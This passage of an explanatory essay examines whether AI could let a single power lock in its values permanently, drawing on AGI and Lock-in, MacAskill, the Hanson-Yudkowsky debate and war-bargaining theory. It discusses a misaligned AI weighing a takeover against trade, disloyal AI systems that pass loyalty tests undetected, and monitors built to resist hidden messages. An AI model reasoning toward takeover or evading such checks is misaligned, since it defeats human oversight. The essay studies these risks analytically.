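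As copies are added, even a small chance of a shared flaw soon becomes the main source of error. If there is a 1% chance of a common flaw and the copies otherwise drift independently, the majority of 11 copies is wrong about 1.03% of the time. Adding more copies can remove only the extra 0.03 percentage points. Copies of one AI system are likely to share flaws because they come from the same training. A misleading argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all, including the supervisors and the newly started judges.

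Different briefings might expose such a flaw by leading some copies to disagree. An institution that found an argument that caused such disagreement could choose a safe but imperfect answer to the question and build simple AI filters to block the argument. A more fearful institution could forbid all unnecessary philosophy, or even stop technological progress so that its systems never faced a problem they had not already considered. This might preserve values that would not survive reflection. But a filter can only block arguments that its designers know how to recognize, and a ban on philosophy might be hard to separate from a ban on technology, because inventions often raise new questions about how to use them.

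Every institution willing to reflect deeply might eventually reach similar conclusions, for example because there are moral truths to discover. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that in that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values. A reflective singleton might still last, but its founders' original values would not determine what it ended up doing.

### Keeping challengers down

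Even an institution that remains loyal to its goals could fall to a natural disaster or an attack. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilization should be much harder to destroy. It would be immune to biological disease. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing the plants they eat, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

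Human opponents would have little leverage. Loyal AI systems would run the power stations, factories and army, so people could not hurt the institution by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and AI agents could watch them for signs of a plot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a rich AI economy could afford one AI watcher for every person, but they doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from gaining powerful weapons and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could build a rival. It might not have to censor political ideas, because dissidents could do little without support from the army or police.

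They worry most about cybersecurity. A highly centralized world might depend on the same software everywhere, so one successful attack could do damage that a more divided world would have escaped. Redundant copies protect against a failed data centre, but they may all contain the same security hole. This is the same problem as with the 11 voters, except that here an attacker is looking for the common flaw.

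An institution that prevents revolution could still leave its population with political power. It could use the same methods to protect elections, and change its policies whenever voters told it to. MacAskill describes an AGI that would enforce a constitution in much the same way as AI systems could enforce a treaty between rivals. The constitution could allow amendments or forbid them. In a singleton with free elections, the form of government could last for millions of years while voters remained able to change much of what it did.

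### Populations designed to be loyal

A ruler might eventually have no dissidents to watch. Caplan writes in the abstract of *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The brutality was mainly meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. The attempt did enormous harm, and Soviet party members lost their faith anyway.

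MacAskill thinks advanced technology could achieve the same result without violence. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what they want. With enough progress in biology, parents or governments might choose human children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with beings who sincerely approved of the regime. MacAskill argues that such a dictatorship need not be totalitarian, because it would have no reason to spy on citizens who are certain never to rebel. It might have no secret police or censorship, and every opinion poll would show overwhelming support.

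A designer can choose the values that new citizens start with but can't easily be certain those values will last, because the citizens will go on learning and could drift like any other minds. An institution might be able to reset its military AI every day, but it could hardly reset a whole population without serious harm. A cautious ruler would probably keep some surveillance as insurance. During the transition, people born before the change would also keep their existing values until they died or agreed to alter them.

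Designed values could also become fixed without a dictator. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop in a society that made each generation agree with the last. Even families acting freely might together preserve the moral mistakes of their time.

### Lock-in escape velocity

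No regime would start with all these tools. It would still reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity if it had enough protection to last its first 10 years and used them to secure the next 20, then used those 20 to secure the next 40.

Doubling the length of each successive stage makes a great difference. The table uses illustrative risks to compare a regime that has a fixed risk of falling in each decade with regimes that have a fixed risk in each stage, where the stages last 10, 20, 40 years and so on.

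| Risk of falling | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in each decade | 0.003% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% in each doubling stage | 48% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% in each doubling stage | 93% | 84% | 69% |

A million years spans only 17 stages and a trillion years only 37, so a regime that keeps its risk of falling fairly low in each stage can last a very long time. But if that risk stays the same from stage to stage, the regime will still fall eventually, like the singleton in the two-state model whose break-up rate declined too slowly.

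The regime would probably be most vulnerable in its first stages, because it would still depend on human soldiers and untested AI. But its leaders would have ordinary reasons to try to make it last. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI could speed up technological and political change so much that people might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years. Leaders who only wanted to stay in office for their natural lifetimes might therefore have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had built systems to inspect AI and enforce agreements, further stability might require little extra spending. New medicines could also let them live much longer, which would give them reason to want stability for longer.

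A group would not have to decide at the outset what it wanted to preserve. It could begin by protecting its own position, or by banning a few terrible weapons, and lock in its other values over the following centuries as it grew more confident in them. MacAskill thinks the point of no return might therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. The process could start with good intentions, and there might be no single moment when anyone chose lock-in.

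### How long, and how likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that people could align AI and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one willing to give up growth and new technology would rarely meet anything that could change its values. Remaining stable for trillions of years would be harder. The Earth will become uninhabitable in one or two billion years, so the civilization would have to keep enough technology to move to other stars. Unknown physical events might also disrupt it, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old. And it might meet aliens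 at least as powerful as itself, although the models they trust most put the first encounter billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. In their view, the arguments justify at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

These are judgements about whether a well-prepared institution could last if it tried. The chance that one will form, try and succeed must be lower. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a related estimate, a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls the task "a tall order", because the regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change.

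Caplan's 5% combines the chance that a world totalitarian government forms with the chance that it survives. If such a government had a 10% chance of forming, it would need a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years to match that figure. The estimate also leaves out democratic singletons and those run by AI for its own purposes. Caplan made it in 2008, before anyone had worked out in detail how a regime might replace its soldiers and officials with AI.

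## The case that trade and the spread of technology keep power plural

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would get far enough ahead to create a singleton. He debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a second, live debate in June 2011. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that it could take over the world before anyone could react. Hanson expected many firms and countries to advance together, because they would buy, copy and steal one another's inventions. He also thought that a power that did pull ahead would usually do better by trading with the others than by conquering them.

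### How inventions spread

Hanson considered the case he felt he understood best, the first emulations of human brains. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would bring huge investment to rival groups, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first emulation would probably cost too much to be useful, and most of the later savings would come from many small improvements. Different groups might be the first to make an emulation, to sell one, and to make them cheap.

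Knowledge can escape from a leading project when its researchers publish their results or move to a new employer. Rivals can also imitate a product once they see that it works, or buy or steal the technology. The leader can close some of these channels by banning publication and guarding its computers. Carl Shulman, who took part in the debate and later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and armies for much longer. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathized with communism. Its security worked better against the Nazis, with whom few of them sympathized.

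Refusing to sell is more costly. A project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up money it could spend on chips, energy and other people's inventions, and may fall behind rivals that trade. Hanson thought developers would find the revenue from emulations irresistible even if sales caused more leaks. But a rich parent company could pay a secretive project's bills for several years, and a government could do so for longer, so his argument is weaker for a state project than for a start-up.

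Hanson thinks people underestimate how much every group depends on the rest of the world. In a 1999 essay he quoted in the debate, he wrote that futurists often imagine self-sufficient space colonies, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and almost nobody wants one. He thought people who imagine one small group outpacing the world make the same mistake. Yudkowsky replied that automation can reduce this dependence. He argued that a factory with even a few human workers has to run at human speed, so the largest gains come when the last worker leaves. He also observed that most computers do their own work on general-purpose chips instead of sending it to distant specialists.

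Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would form different internal concepts of even something as simple as an apple, so neither could use the other's knowledge directly. Hanson expected commercial developers to settle on common standards, and he expected groups that shared improvements to outcompete developers who started from scratch on their own. Language models have since given some support to both men. They draw on an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson said a capable AI would have to, but developers train them by feeding raw text into a general architecture, an approach Hanson had dismissed.

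Yudkowsky distinguished three ways progress might go. It might be so smooth that nobody could dominate even if every project kept its discoveries secret. It might be steep enough for a secretive project to pull ahead through compound growth, but not if the projects shared their work. Or it might include jumps so large that one discovery could let its finder take over the world, even after years of sharing. He thought AI fit the third case.

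Hanson asked what made AI so different from earlier technologies that had let some producers undercut others. He thought humans gained a vast lead over other animals because the animals could not copy human inventions, while farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them. On this account, a leader is dangerous when those behind it cannot use its discoveries, which Bostrom fears may happen late in a takeoff.

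Faster growth would also make any given delay in copying more serious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by a critic, quotes a later post in which Hanson says the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and might double every few months after a transition to AI. At the present rate, a one-year lead means about 5% more output. If output doubled every three months, the same lead would mean sixteen times as much. For power to remain as evenly spread as Hanson expects, copying would have to speed up along with invention.

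### Comparative advantage

Even a leader that nobody can catch may want to trade. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country can profit from trade with another that is worse at producing everything, provided that the other country's disadvantage is larger in some goods than in others.

Suppose country A has advanced AI and country B does not. In one day, B can make one batch of medicine or one tonne of steel, while A can make 1,000 batches of medicine or 100 tonnes of steel. A gives up ten batches of medicine for every tonne of steel it makes, but B gives up only one. If they trade at five batches per tonne, A gets each tonne for five batches instead of ten, and B gets five batches for a day's work instead of one.

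B gains much more from this trade than A does, relative to what each can make alone. Each tonne A buys from B saves A five batches of medicine, or 0.5% of what A could make in a day. If trade stopped, B would lose most of its medicine, while A would lose very little. B therefore can't protect itself by threatening to stop trading.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Landowners can grow their own food, but people who own nothing must live on what they earn, which may not buy enough food once AI systems are competing for the same land and energy. Shulman argued that a powerful group normally has selfish reasons not to destroy a weaker one, because it can trade with it or tax it. He thought those reasons would disappear if the weaker group's labour earned less than it cost to keep its members alive and the materials they used were worth more to others.

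Hanson expected people to live partly on income from investments. Shulman replied that investors could keep their wealth only if they could reliably control the emulations doing the work. But if such control were possible, he argued, somebody could also use it to create a singleton.

### Renting or seizing

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade with isolation. It leaves out the possibility that A seizes B's land and power stations and puts its own AI to work on them. To know whether A would gain, we have to compare seizing B's resources with renting them.

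Suppose that B's land and energy produce 1 unit of value a year when B uses them, and would produce 100 if A did. B should accept any rent above 1. If they agree on 3, A keeps 97 units a year without a fight. Seizing the land would save A only the rent, so it would be a mistake if conquering and guarding the land cost more than 3 units a year. A war that permanently reduced the land's output by 5% would lose A more than the rent it saved. But if B charged 50, A could gain a great deal by seizing the land.

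A leader therefore gains little from seizure if rents are low, if fighting would ruin what it wants, if it mainly needs the willing help of skilled people, or if it can get similar resources elsewhere, perhaps from empty deserts or asteroids. B could make itself safer by lowering its rent, but if it kept doing so it would eventually be independent only in name.

Yudkowsky thought an AI with goals unlike ours would gain far more from conquest than from trade. In his example, only the AI has advanced nanotechnology, and it would get 10 units of value from sharing and trading or 1,000 from taking over the universe. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, it would do better on average by attacking whenever its chance of success was above 1%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the AI can get by trading. If it could rent or buy enough to get 900 units, the threshold would be 90%.

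Hanson answered that peace rests on institutions as well as on the profits from each deal. Powerful agents need property rights to protect them from one another, and robbing the weak might undermine those rights for everyone. He argued that emulations would not exterminate humans, mainly because this would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. Shulman was less reassured. He said most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved taking the property of an unusually prosperous minority and killing its members.

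Colonization gives another reason for doubt, since many states protected their own citizens' property while taking land from outsiders. Hanson's argument works best when several powers are strong enough to punish a thief and each fears becoming the next victim. It helps explain how a plural world could stay plural, but a power that nobody could punish would have much less reason to respect the law.

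### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain

How much B can charge for its land depends partly on what would happen if A attacked. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He showed that under fairly broad conditions there is always a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

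Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.8, and war would do 0.05 of damage to each side. On average, A would get 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 from fighting, and B would get 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Both would do better with any split that gave A between 0.75 and 0.85 than by fighting. The width of this range, 0.10, is the total damage war would do.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide the prize in many ways. He thinks indivisible prizes are rarely the real obstacle, because states can add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. He argues that rational states might still fight, mainly because they have private information they cannot safely reveal or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

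The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the problem of private information. Japan's leaders knew their army was much better than the Russians thought. If they had said so, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win could have ruined the plan. A government with a secret breakthrough in AI would face the same problem, because it could prove its strength only by revealing something its rivals might copy or attack.

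A bargain may prevent war without preserving B's independence. If A's chance of winning were 0.99 and the damage to each side were still 0.05, B would expect to lose more by fighting than by handing over the whole prize. The two might settle peacefully on terms that gave A everything. B would be in a stronger position if it could still do great damage, for instance with nuclear weapons. If the damage to A were 0.5, A would do better with any share above 0.49 than by fighting. B would also suffer terribly in such a war, so neither side could be sure which would give way.

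B might also lose its independence gradually. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) models territory as a source of military strength. If small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, A and B never fight. A makes a series of demands, each of which B is just willing to accept. The demands stop growing roughly when A's share of the territory has caught up with its chance of winning a war. If each gain keeps A's military strength ahead of its territorial share, B eventually loses all its territory.

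### When power shifts quickly

Bargaining can also fail if one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong this year, but A's progress in AI will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.8 next year. Each side still loses 0.05 of the prize by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.45 of the prize. Once A is stronger, it will accept nothing below 0.75, so B will get at most 0.25.

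Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split to a war today, but A cannot commit itself to honouring the split next year, the same problem that hampers treaties. Even if A offered B the whole prize for the first year, that would not make up for a long future with a share of 0.25 or less, so B does better by attacking immediately. As Fearon points out, B can have reason to attack even if it never expects A to attack, because it fears the peace that a stronger A will impose.

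Powell gives a simple condition for this kind of war when both states care greatly about the future. Let *d* be the share of the prize that war would destroy, and let Δ be the sudden increase in A's chance of winning. B attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 10% of the prize, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 1%, just over one point is enough. If it destroys half, no increase is large enough, because Δ cannot be greater than 1.

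Bloodless weapons might weaken a leading state's scruples about conquest, but they would also make preventive war more tempting to its rivals. A slow shift in power is easier to manage, because the rising side can compensate its rival a little at a time. The danger is greatest when AI changes the balance of power suddenly and also keeps the losses from fighting low.

Fearon's main historical example is the start of the First World War. German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have promised not to press Germany's ally Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear was not enough to cause the war alone, but probably made it more likely when combined with other causes.

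A preventive war might not keep power plural. In the models, the winner gets the whole prize, so B's attack ends with one side dominating. In practice, B might stop after destroying A's data centres. Both countries would then survive, but the attack, like other sabotage, might only delay domination by one of them.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can make peace easier by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting a rival take territory to match their own gains. An AI leader might similarly share its models or computers. Hanson suggested that rival projects could buy shares in one another, so that each would profit from the others' success. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who can sometimes buy control of a threatening country instead of fighting it.

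Shares protect their owner only if the winning project still pays its shareholders after it becomes powerful. Shared technology is better protection, because the recipient already has it and the project that shared it can't easily take it back. But Yudkowsky worried that someone in a sharing agreement might hold back a trick that let them run emulations ten times as fast as everyone else. The faster a small secret advantage could grow, the better inspectors would have to be at detecting it.

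Rivals may have to spend heavily on defence even when neither is gaining on the other. Powell shows that a state may choose war if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose A spends 2% of its output every year on deterring B, and values next year's output 5% less than this year's. All of A's future spending on deterrence is then equivalent to losing about 40% of one year's output now. If A discounts the future by only 1% a year, it is equivalent to losing about two years' output. A ruler who expected to live for centuries might discount the future this little, and so accept a much more expensive war to eliminate a rival.

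### Coalitions against the leader

Weaker powers can also combine against the strongest. If A has 40% of the world's military power, B has 35% and C has 25%, then B and C together can outmatch A. They may not need to win a war, because A may settle for less than world control if conquest would bring heavy enough losses.

The coalition has to form before A outgrows it. If A's power doubles every year while B's and C's grow by 10%, A will be stronger than both of them together after about eight months. Governments often take longer than that to negotiate a trade agreement, and an alliance for a possible war would require much more trust. B and C would each prefer the other to pay for the weapons and suffer most of the fighting.

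A could also promise C security and a generous share of its new wealth in return for staying neutral. C would have good reason to be suspicious, because A could break the promise once it had defeated B. But C might be equally afraid that B would defeat A and become the next dominant power.

Uncertainty about the leader's aims can cause further delay. Powell describes how Britain and France made increasingly large concessions to Hitler in the 1930s in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, a senior British Foreign Office official, accepted that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but warned against rushing to that conclusion. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became much more confident that they could not satisfy him. They still had time to join a coalition that eventually defeated him, but they might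 not have had enough time against a rival that was doubling its strength every year.

If A's lead comes from technology, the coalition would also have to protect its secrets, or A could use everyone else's inventions while keeping its own secret. One project can guard its discoveries more easily than dozens of countries can, since each extra member gives spies another place to look. The coalition might need a powerful central authority to prevent leaks and stop its members from trading with A. If the coalition won, that authority might be well placed to become a singleton itself.

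### Trade or merger

The case for a plural world also assumes that advanced AI systems would remain separate. Seb Krier, a policy researcher, gave a reason to expect this in a social media post that *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* quotes and criticizes. He argued that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, and that one AI model cannot do everything because it costs money to run and can process only a limited amount of information at once. If he is right, AI systems would still need something like firms and markets. Hanson's argument about property rights adds a reason for them to settle disputes by law.

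*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* disputes this, questioning why AI systems would stay separate enough to trade. People trade partly because they can't copy a skill from one brain to another. An AI that had mastered contract law might be able to give others the skill at once by sending them the relevant weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. People use contracts because they can't read one another's intentions, but parts of a unified AI could inspect one another directly and would need neither contracts nor money.

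Several readers objected in the comments. One thought that systems that kept learning separately might become too different to exchange weights. Others pointed out that each job requires different information, including private company documents, so a single base model might still produce many specialists. Another compared borrowed weights to borrowed software, which can be expensive to integrate and may contain something harmful.

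The last objection matters most between rival powers. Copies that belong to one government can share weights freely, but a Chinese military AI that loaded weights from an American one might also acquire a hidden loyalty to the United States. Two powers with different goals would have to agree on the merged system's goals before they could safely combine their AI systems. That is as hard as negotiating a treaty, and they would have the same reasons to fear cheating. Ease of copying might therefore unite the AI systems within each power long before it united the powers.

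Mutual inspection could let rivals A and B enforce treaties and remain peaceful trading partners. But they could also use it to verify the goals of a merged system, and merging would save both the cost of arming against each other.

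## The case that a single power would decay or break up

A singleton might form by conquest or merger and still not last. It could stagnate for lack of competition, lose control of the AI systems that work for it, split into factions, or give its power away. Stagnation alone would not end it, because a world government that wastes half its taxes and invents nothing is still a singleton as long as nobody can resist it. It stops being one only when some group can refuse its orders and survive, or when it steps down.

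### Decay without rivals

In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would improve with age, as some systems do, or rot, as others do. Large software systems rot because each new feature or change of hardware tangles together parts that used to work separately. This makes the next change more expensive, until the owners replace the whole system. Legal codes become tangled similarly, though a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But life on Earth as a whole has kept spreading into new environments while individual organisms died, and industries with many competing firms keep innovating.

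Hanson leaves his question open, but the examples suggest that an industry improves partly because customers can leave a bad firm for a better one, whereas nobody could leave a world government. He also expects politicians who face no foreign competition to spend more of their effort fighting one another over the spoils.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists the forces that now limit the damage from a badly run state. More successful rivals may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology eventually filter in, and the example of flourishing societies elsewhere may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help people under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", and that such a government would make the problem of ignorant voters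 worse.

The same forces bring governments down, so a singleton that didn't face them would probably be worse run but harder to remove, as Hanson accepts in another post on Overcoming Bias.

Hanson cites research on Overcoming Bias suggesting that a firm's growth slows with age but its risk of dying does not change, so a firm can perform worse without becoming more likely to fail. Ancient states may have been different. Hanson later added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a survival analysis of premodern societies by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he describes as showing that such states decayed with time. A singleton whose break-up rate rose with age could never reach lock-in escape velocity. But premodern states usually had neighbours ready to exploit their weakness, and a singleton would have none.

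Decay creates a rival only if it weakens the government more than it weakens challengers. Suppose a world government starts out 1,000 times as strong as its strongest challenger. If its strength falls by 1% a year while the challenger's stays the same, they will be equal after about 690 years. If it falls by 0.1% a year, this takes about 6,900 years. But if the government runs the economy so badly that everyone's strength falls at the same rate, the challenger never catches up. The most dangerous decay would therefore be in the army, the surveillance system and the software that runs them. For example, engineers might become afraid to change a tangled security system in case they broke it, and the system could then fall to one clever attack even after keeping out ordinary dissidents for centuries.

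The best reply to Hanson is that a singleton could halt technological and social change, an option that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Hanson says software rots because its owners keep adapting it to new features, hardware and customers. If nothing around it changed, most of the rot would stop. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that immortality alone does not preserve values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. But these have all had to adapt to a changing world, and few have made staying the same their main aim. Hanson's examples are strong evidence that a singleton that wants to keep growing would be unstable, but much weaker evidence that one content to stagnate would be.

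A growing singleton could still replace its tangled systems from time to time, as software companies do. Each replacement would be risky, because its designers could build in loyalty to themselves. As another remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton maintain a variety of societies within its borders. People could then compare them and copy whatever worked. To be useful, the societies would need enough freedom to try things that the central government thought mistaken. But more freedom would also increase the chance that one of them would eventually become strong enough to resist that government.

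Hanson doubts that existing kinds of government could run a whole world for long. He expects a world government to promise more than it can deliver, and to inspire little loyalty because it would have no foreign enemy to unite its people. He thinks the first attempt is likely to end badly, with many people vowing never to try again, although a later, better-prepared attempt would be more likely to last.

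He is more worried about a competent world government. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one run by futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If its goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. Meanwhile, its culture could drift in a way that led a comfortable population to shrink towards extinction. Such a singleton would end when its population died out, without ever losing a war or breaking up.

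### Selection among agencies and copies

A singleton's aims could change even if none of the people and AI systems that serve it changed their own. In *On Value Drift* (2018), a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes changes within a mind from changes in which minds have influence. Even if engineers kept every AI system's values from drifting, the values governing the world would still change if systems with some values won more contests than systems with others, or gained influence by luck.

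Suppose a singleton has two agencies, both staffed by loyal AI systems. One devotes all its effort to its work. The other spends some of its effort persuading the treasury that its work is important, so its budget grows a little faster. If it starts with 1% of the combined staff and grows 1% a year faster than the other agency, it will have half after about 460 years. If the AI systems work and copy themselves so quickly that the gap is 1% a week, this takes about nine years. This can happen without anyone plotting against the government, as long as the government keeps rewarding agencies for something other than faithful service.

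Carl Shulman describes a stronger version of this pressure in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). In his scenario, an employer tries different training methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulated mind, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deletes the rest. Under fierce competition, employers might have to adopt changes that make their workers more productive but also more likely to go insane or acquire new values. Shulman was describing a world without a singleton, but a singleton that selected its own staff mainly for output would create a similar danger.

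A singleton could also protect itself from this danger by changing which traits competition rewards. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that under certain conditions a globally coordinated policy of this kind is the only possible remedy for harmful evolution. For example, a singleton could limit the number of copies anyone may make, or tax the most aggressive competitors to support everyone else.

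To enforce such a policy, the singleton would have to know who was making copies, how many they were making, and whether anyone had altered them between generations, because a small change could spread through billions of descendants. It would also have to know who controlled computers, energy and money, since a group with a hidden data centre could multiply in secret. It would have to watch its own inspectors for the same kinds of growth and alteration, because an inspection agency that won larger budgets by exaggerating threats would be as much a product of selection as the agencies it inspected.

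Such monitoring could rely on an honest census instead of reading everyone's mind. After ten years, the agency that grew 1% a year faster than the other would have about 1.1% of the combined staff instead of 1%. The census could detect that change centuries before the agency became dominant. If the agency grew 1% a week faster, its share would grow by two-thirds in a year, so the census would have to be much more frequent.

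*AGI and Lock-in* gives the defenders' best argument against selection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider whether something like a computer virus could evolve without a designer. Biological viruses evolve because their genes sometimes change during copying, which produces the variation that natural selection needs. Error correction could make such changes extremely rare in AI systems. Systems would still differ because they had different jobs and experiences, but frequent resets would remove many of these differences, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be copying itself.

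This argument works well for identical AI systems, but agencies have budgets, rules and habits that survive when a singleton resets their staff. The singleton may also have human citizens, or independent AI citizens, whom it does not reset. Even its loyalty tests could select for disloyal systems that the tests can't detect. Suppose one new AI system in 1,000 is disloyal and the tests catch 99% of the disloyal ones. About one system in 100,000 will then be disloyal and still in service. If these systems passed because they share a trait that the tests can't detect, repeating the tests will not remove them. If their numbers grow 1% a week faster than those of the loyal systems, they will make up half the total after about 22 years.

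Hanson concedes in his 2018 post that a world government might be able to prevent both competition and drifting influence. Selection therefore mainly endangers a singleton that fails to watch for it or considers the necessary controls too harsh. It may also threaten the founders' values more than it threatens the singleton itself. An agency that slowly took over the whole government would leave the world with one supreme power, though perhaps with different aims. The world would become multipolar only if at least two groups grew strong enough that neither could overrule the other.

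### Factions

Copies of one mind may not stay on the same side. If one copy commanded the army and another ran the power stations, each would learn things the other did not know. The army's copy could come to believe that the world needed more weapons, while the power stations' copy thought the electricity should go to industry. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of cooperating AI systems, warns that members of such groups may have conflicting goals, and that competition between them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Retraining such a group could also be hard, because its success or failure may not reveal which members need to change.

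Copies of a selfish person might also become rivals, as copies of Stalin presumably would. Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that such a person would have reason to prevent this. Before copying herself, she would want all her future copies to care about one another equally, and she might use training to make them do so.

A singleton could also split even if everyone in it wanted to obey its founding rules. Suppose its constitution says that every citizen must receive an equal share of the world's energy. One citizen then makes a billion copies of herself. One government department counts each copy as a citizen, and another counts them all as one person. Each department thinks the other is breaking the constitution and may feel bound to stop the other by force.

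Choosing a new ruler creates a similar danger. If a government changes its ruler every 20 years, and each succession has a 2% chance of splitting the army, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a split. An ageless ruler could avoid successions but would still have to delegate to subordinates and trust them. If that ruler appointed 10,000 armed commanders a year, and each appointment had a one in a million chance of leading to a split, the chance of getting through even one century without one would be about 37%. These risks are illustrative, and most commanders might be too weak to cause a split.

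*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having one central group interpret the rules. Each AI system would try to do what this group wanted instead of acting on its own understanding of the constitution, and would ask for instructions when it met an unfamiliar case. Supervisors would then only have to check that each system knew roughly what the interpreters would say and meant to follow it. Even if the constitution gave no clear answer about copied citizens, the interpreters could choose one that every department would accept.

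Relying on one interpreter would also create a single point of failure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on their rulings. Shulman's paper describes another protection, designed for treaties between rival powers. Inspectors from different groups would work in joint teams, and each could independently warn the world about cheating. Their messages to the outside would be public and too short to contain hidden codes. A singleton could use such teams to watch its own departments.

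These measures would prevent many quarrels, but they would make control of the interpreters extremely valuable. A conspirator who corrupted most of them could command the whole army without persuading any soldiers. If the interpreters split into two equal camps and each declared the other illegitimate, perfectly obedient AI soldiers loyal to one camp might fight until they had destroyed the other, whereas human soldiers sometimes desert or refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, which can shorten a civil war.

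Even a civil war would not necessarily end the singleton for good. If one side won quickly, the world would again have a single supreme power under new leadership. The lasting danger is a stalemate in which each side has its own weapons, factories and computers. A ruler could make a stalemate less likely by making sure no department had everything it needed to fight alone, though the distances between stars would make that harder.

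### Giving power back

A ruler who could keep power forever might decide not to. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later cede power or reflect at length and change course. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that almost nobody may want to create a permanent institution whose goal even its founders could never change. For example, the founders of a world government might give it power for only 50 years, to protect people during a dangerous period. Loyal AI would then have to help dissolve it on the agreed date, because that would be part of its goal.

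Voters might also choose to break up a democratic singleton. If the chance of this were 1% per century, the singleton would last 10,000 years on average, even if nothing else could end it. Better weapons and surveillance would not make it last longer unless the government used them to overrule the voters.

MacAskill thinks a dictator is more likely to hold on to power. People who seek and win supreme power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against critics, which a dictator never has to do. Power is also useful for almost any purpose. A ruler who wanted to help the poor could do more for them by staying in office, and might think it reckless to let a future government abandon them. MacAskill points out that once a ruler is secure for a short time, the same reasons favour staying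 a little longer.

The chance of a voluntary end therefore depends partly on how many people make the decision. If 20 rulers in succession each had a 5% chance of giving up power, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. A single ageless ruler who settled the question once would have only a 5% chance. But an ageless ruler could also reconsider many times, so replacing mortal rulers with an ageless one makes a voluntary end less likely only if that ruler's mind is hard to change. A long line of rulers might also all come from a system that promoted only people determined to keep power.

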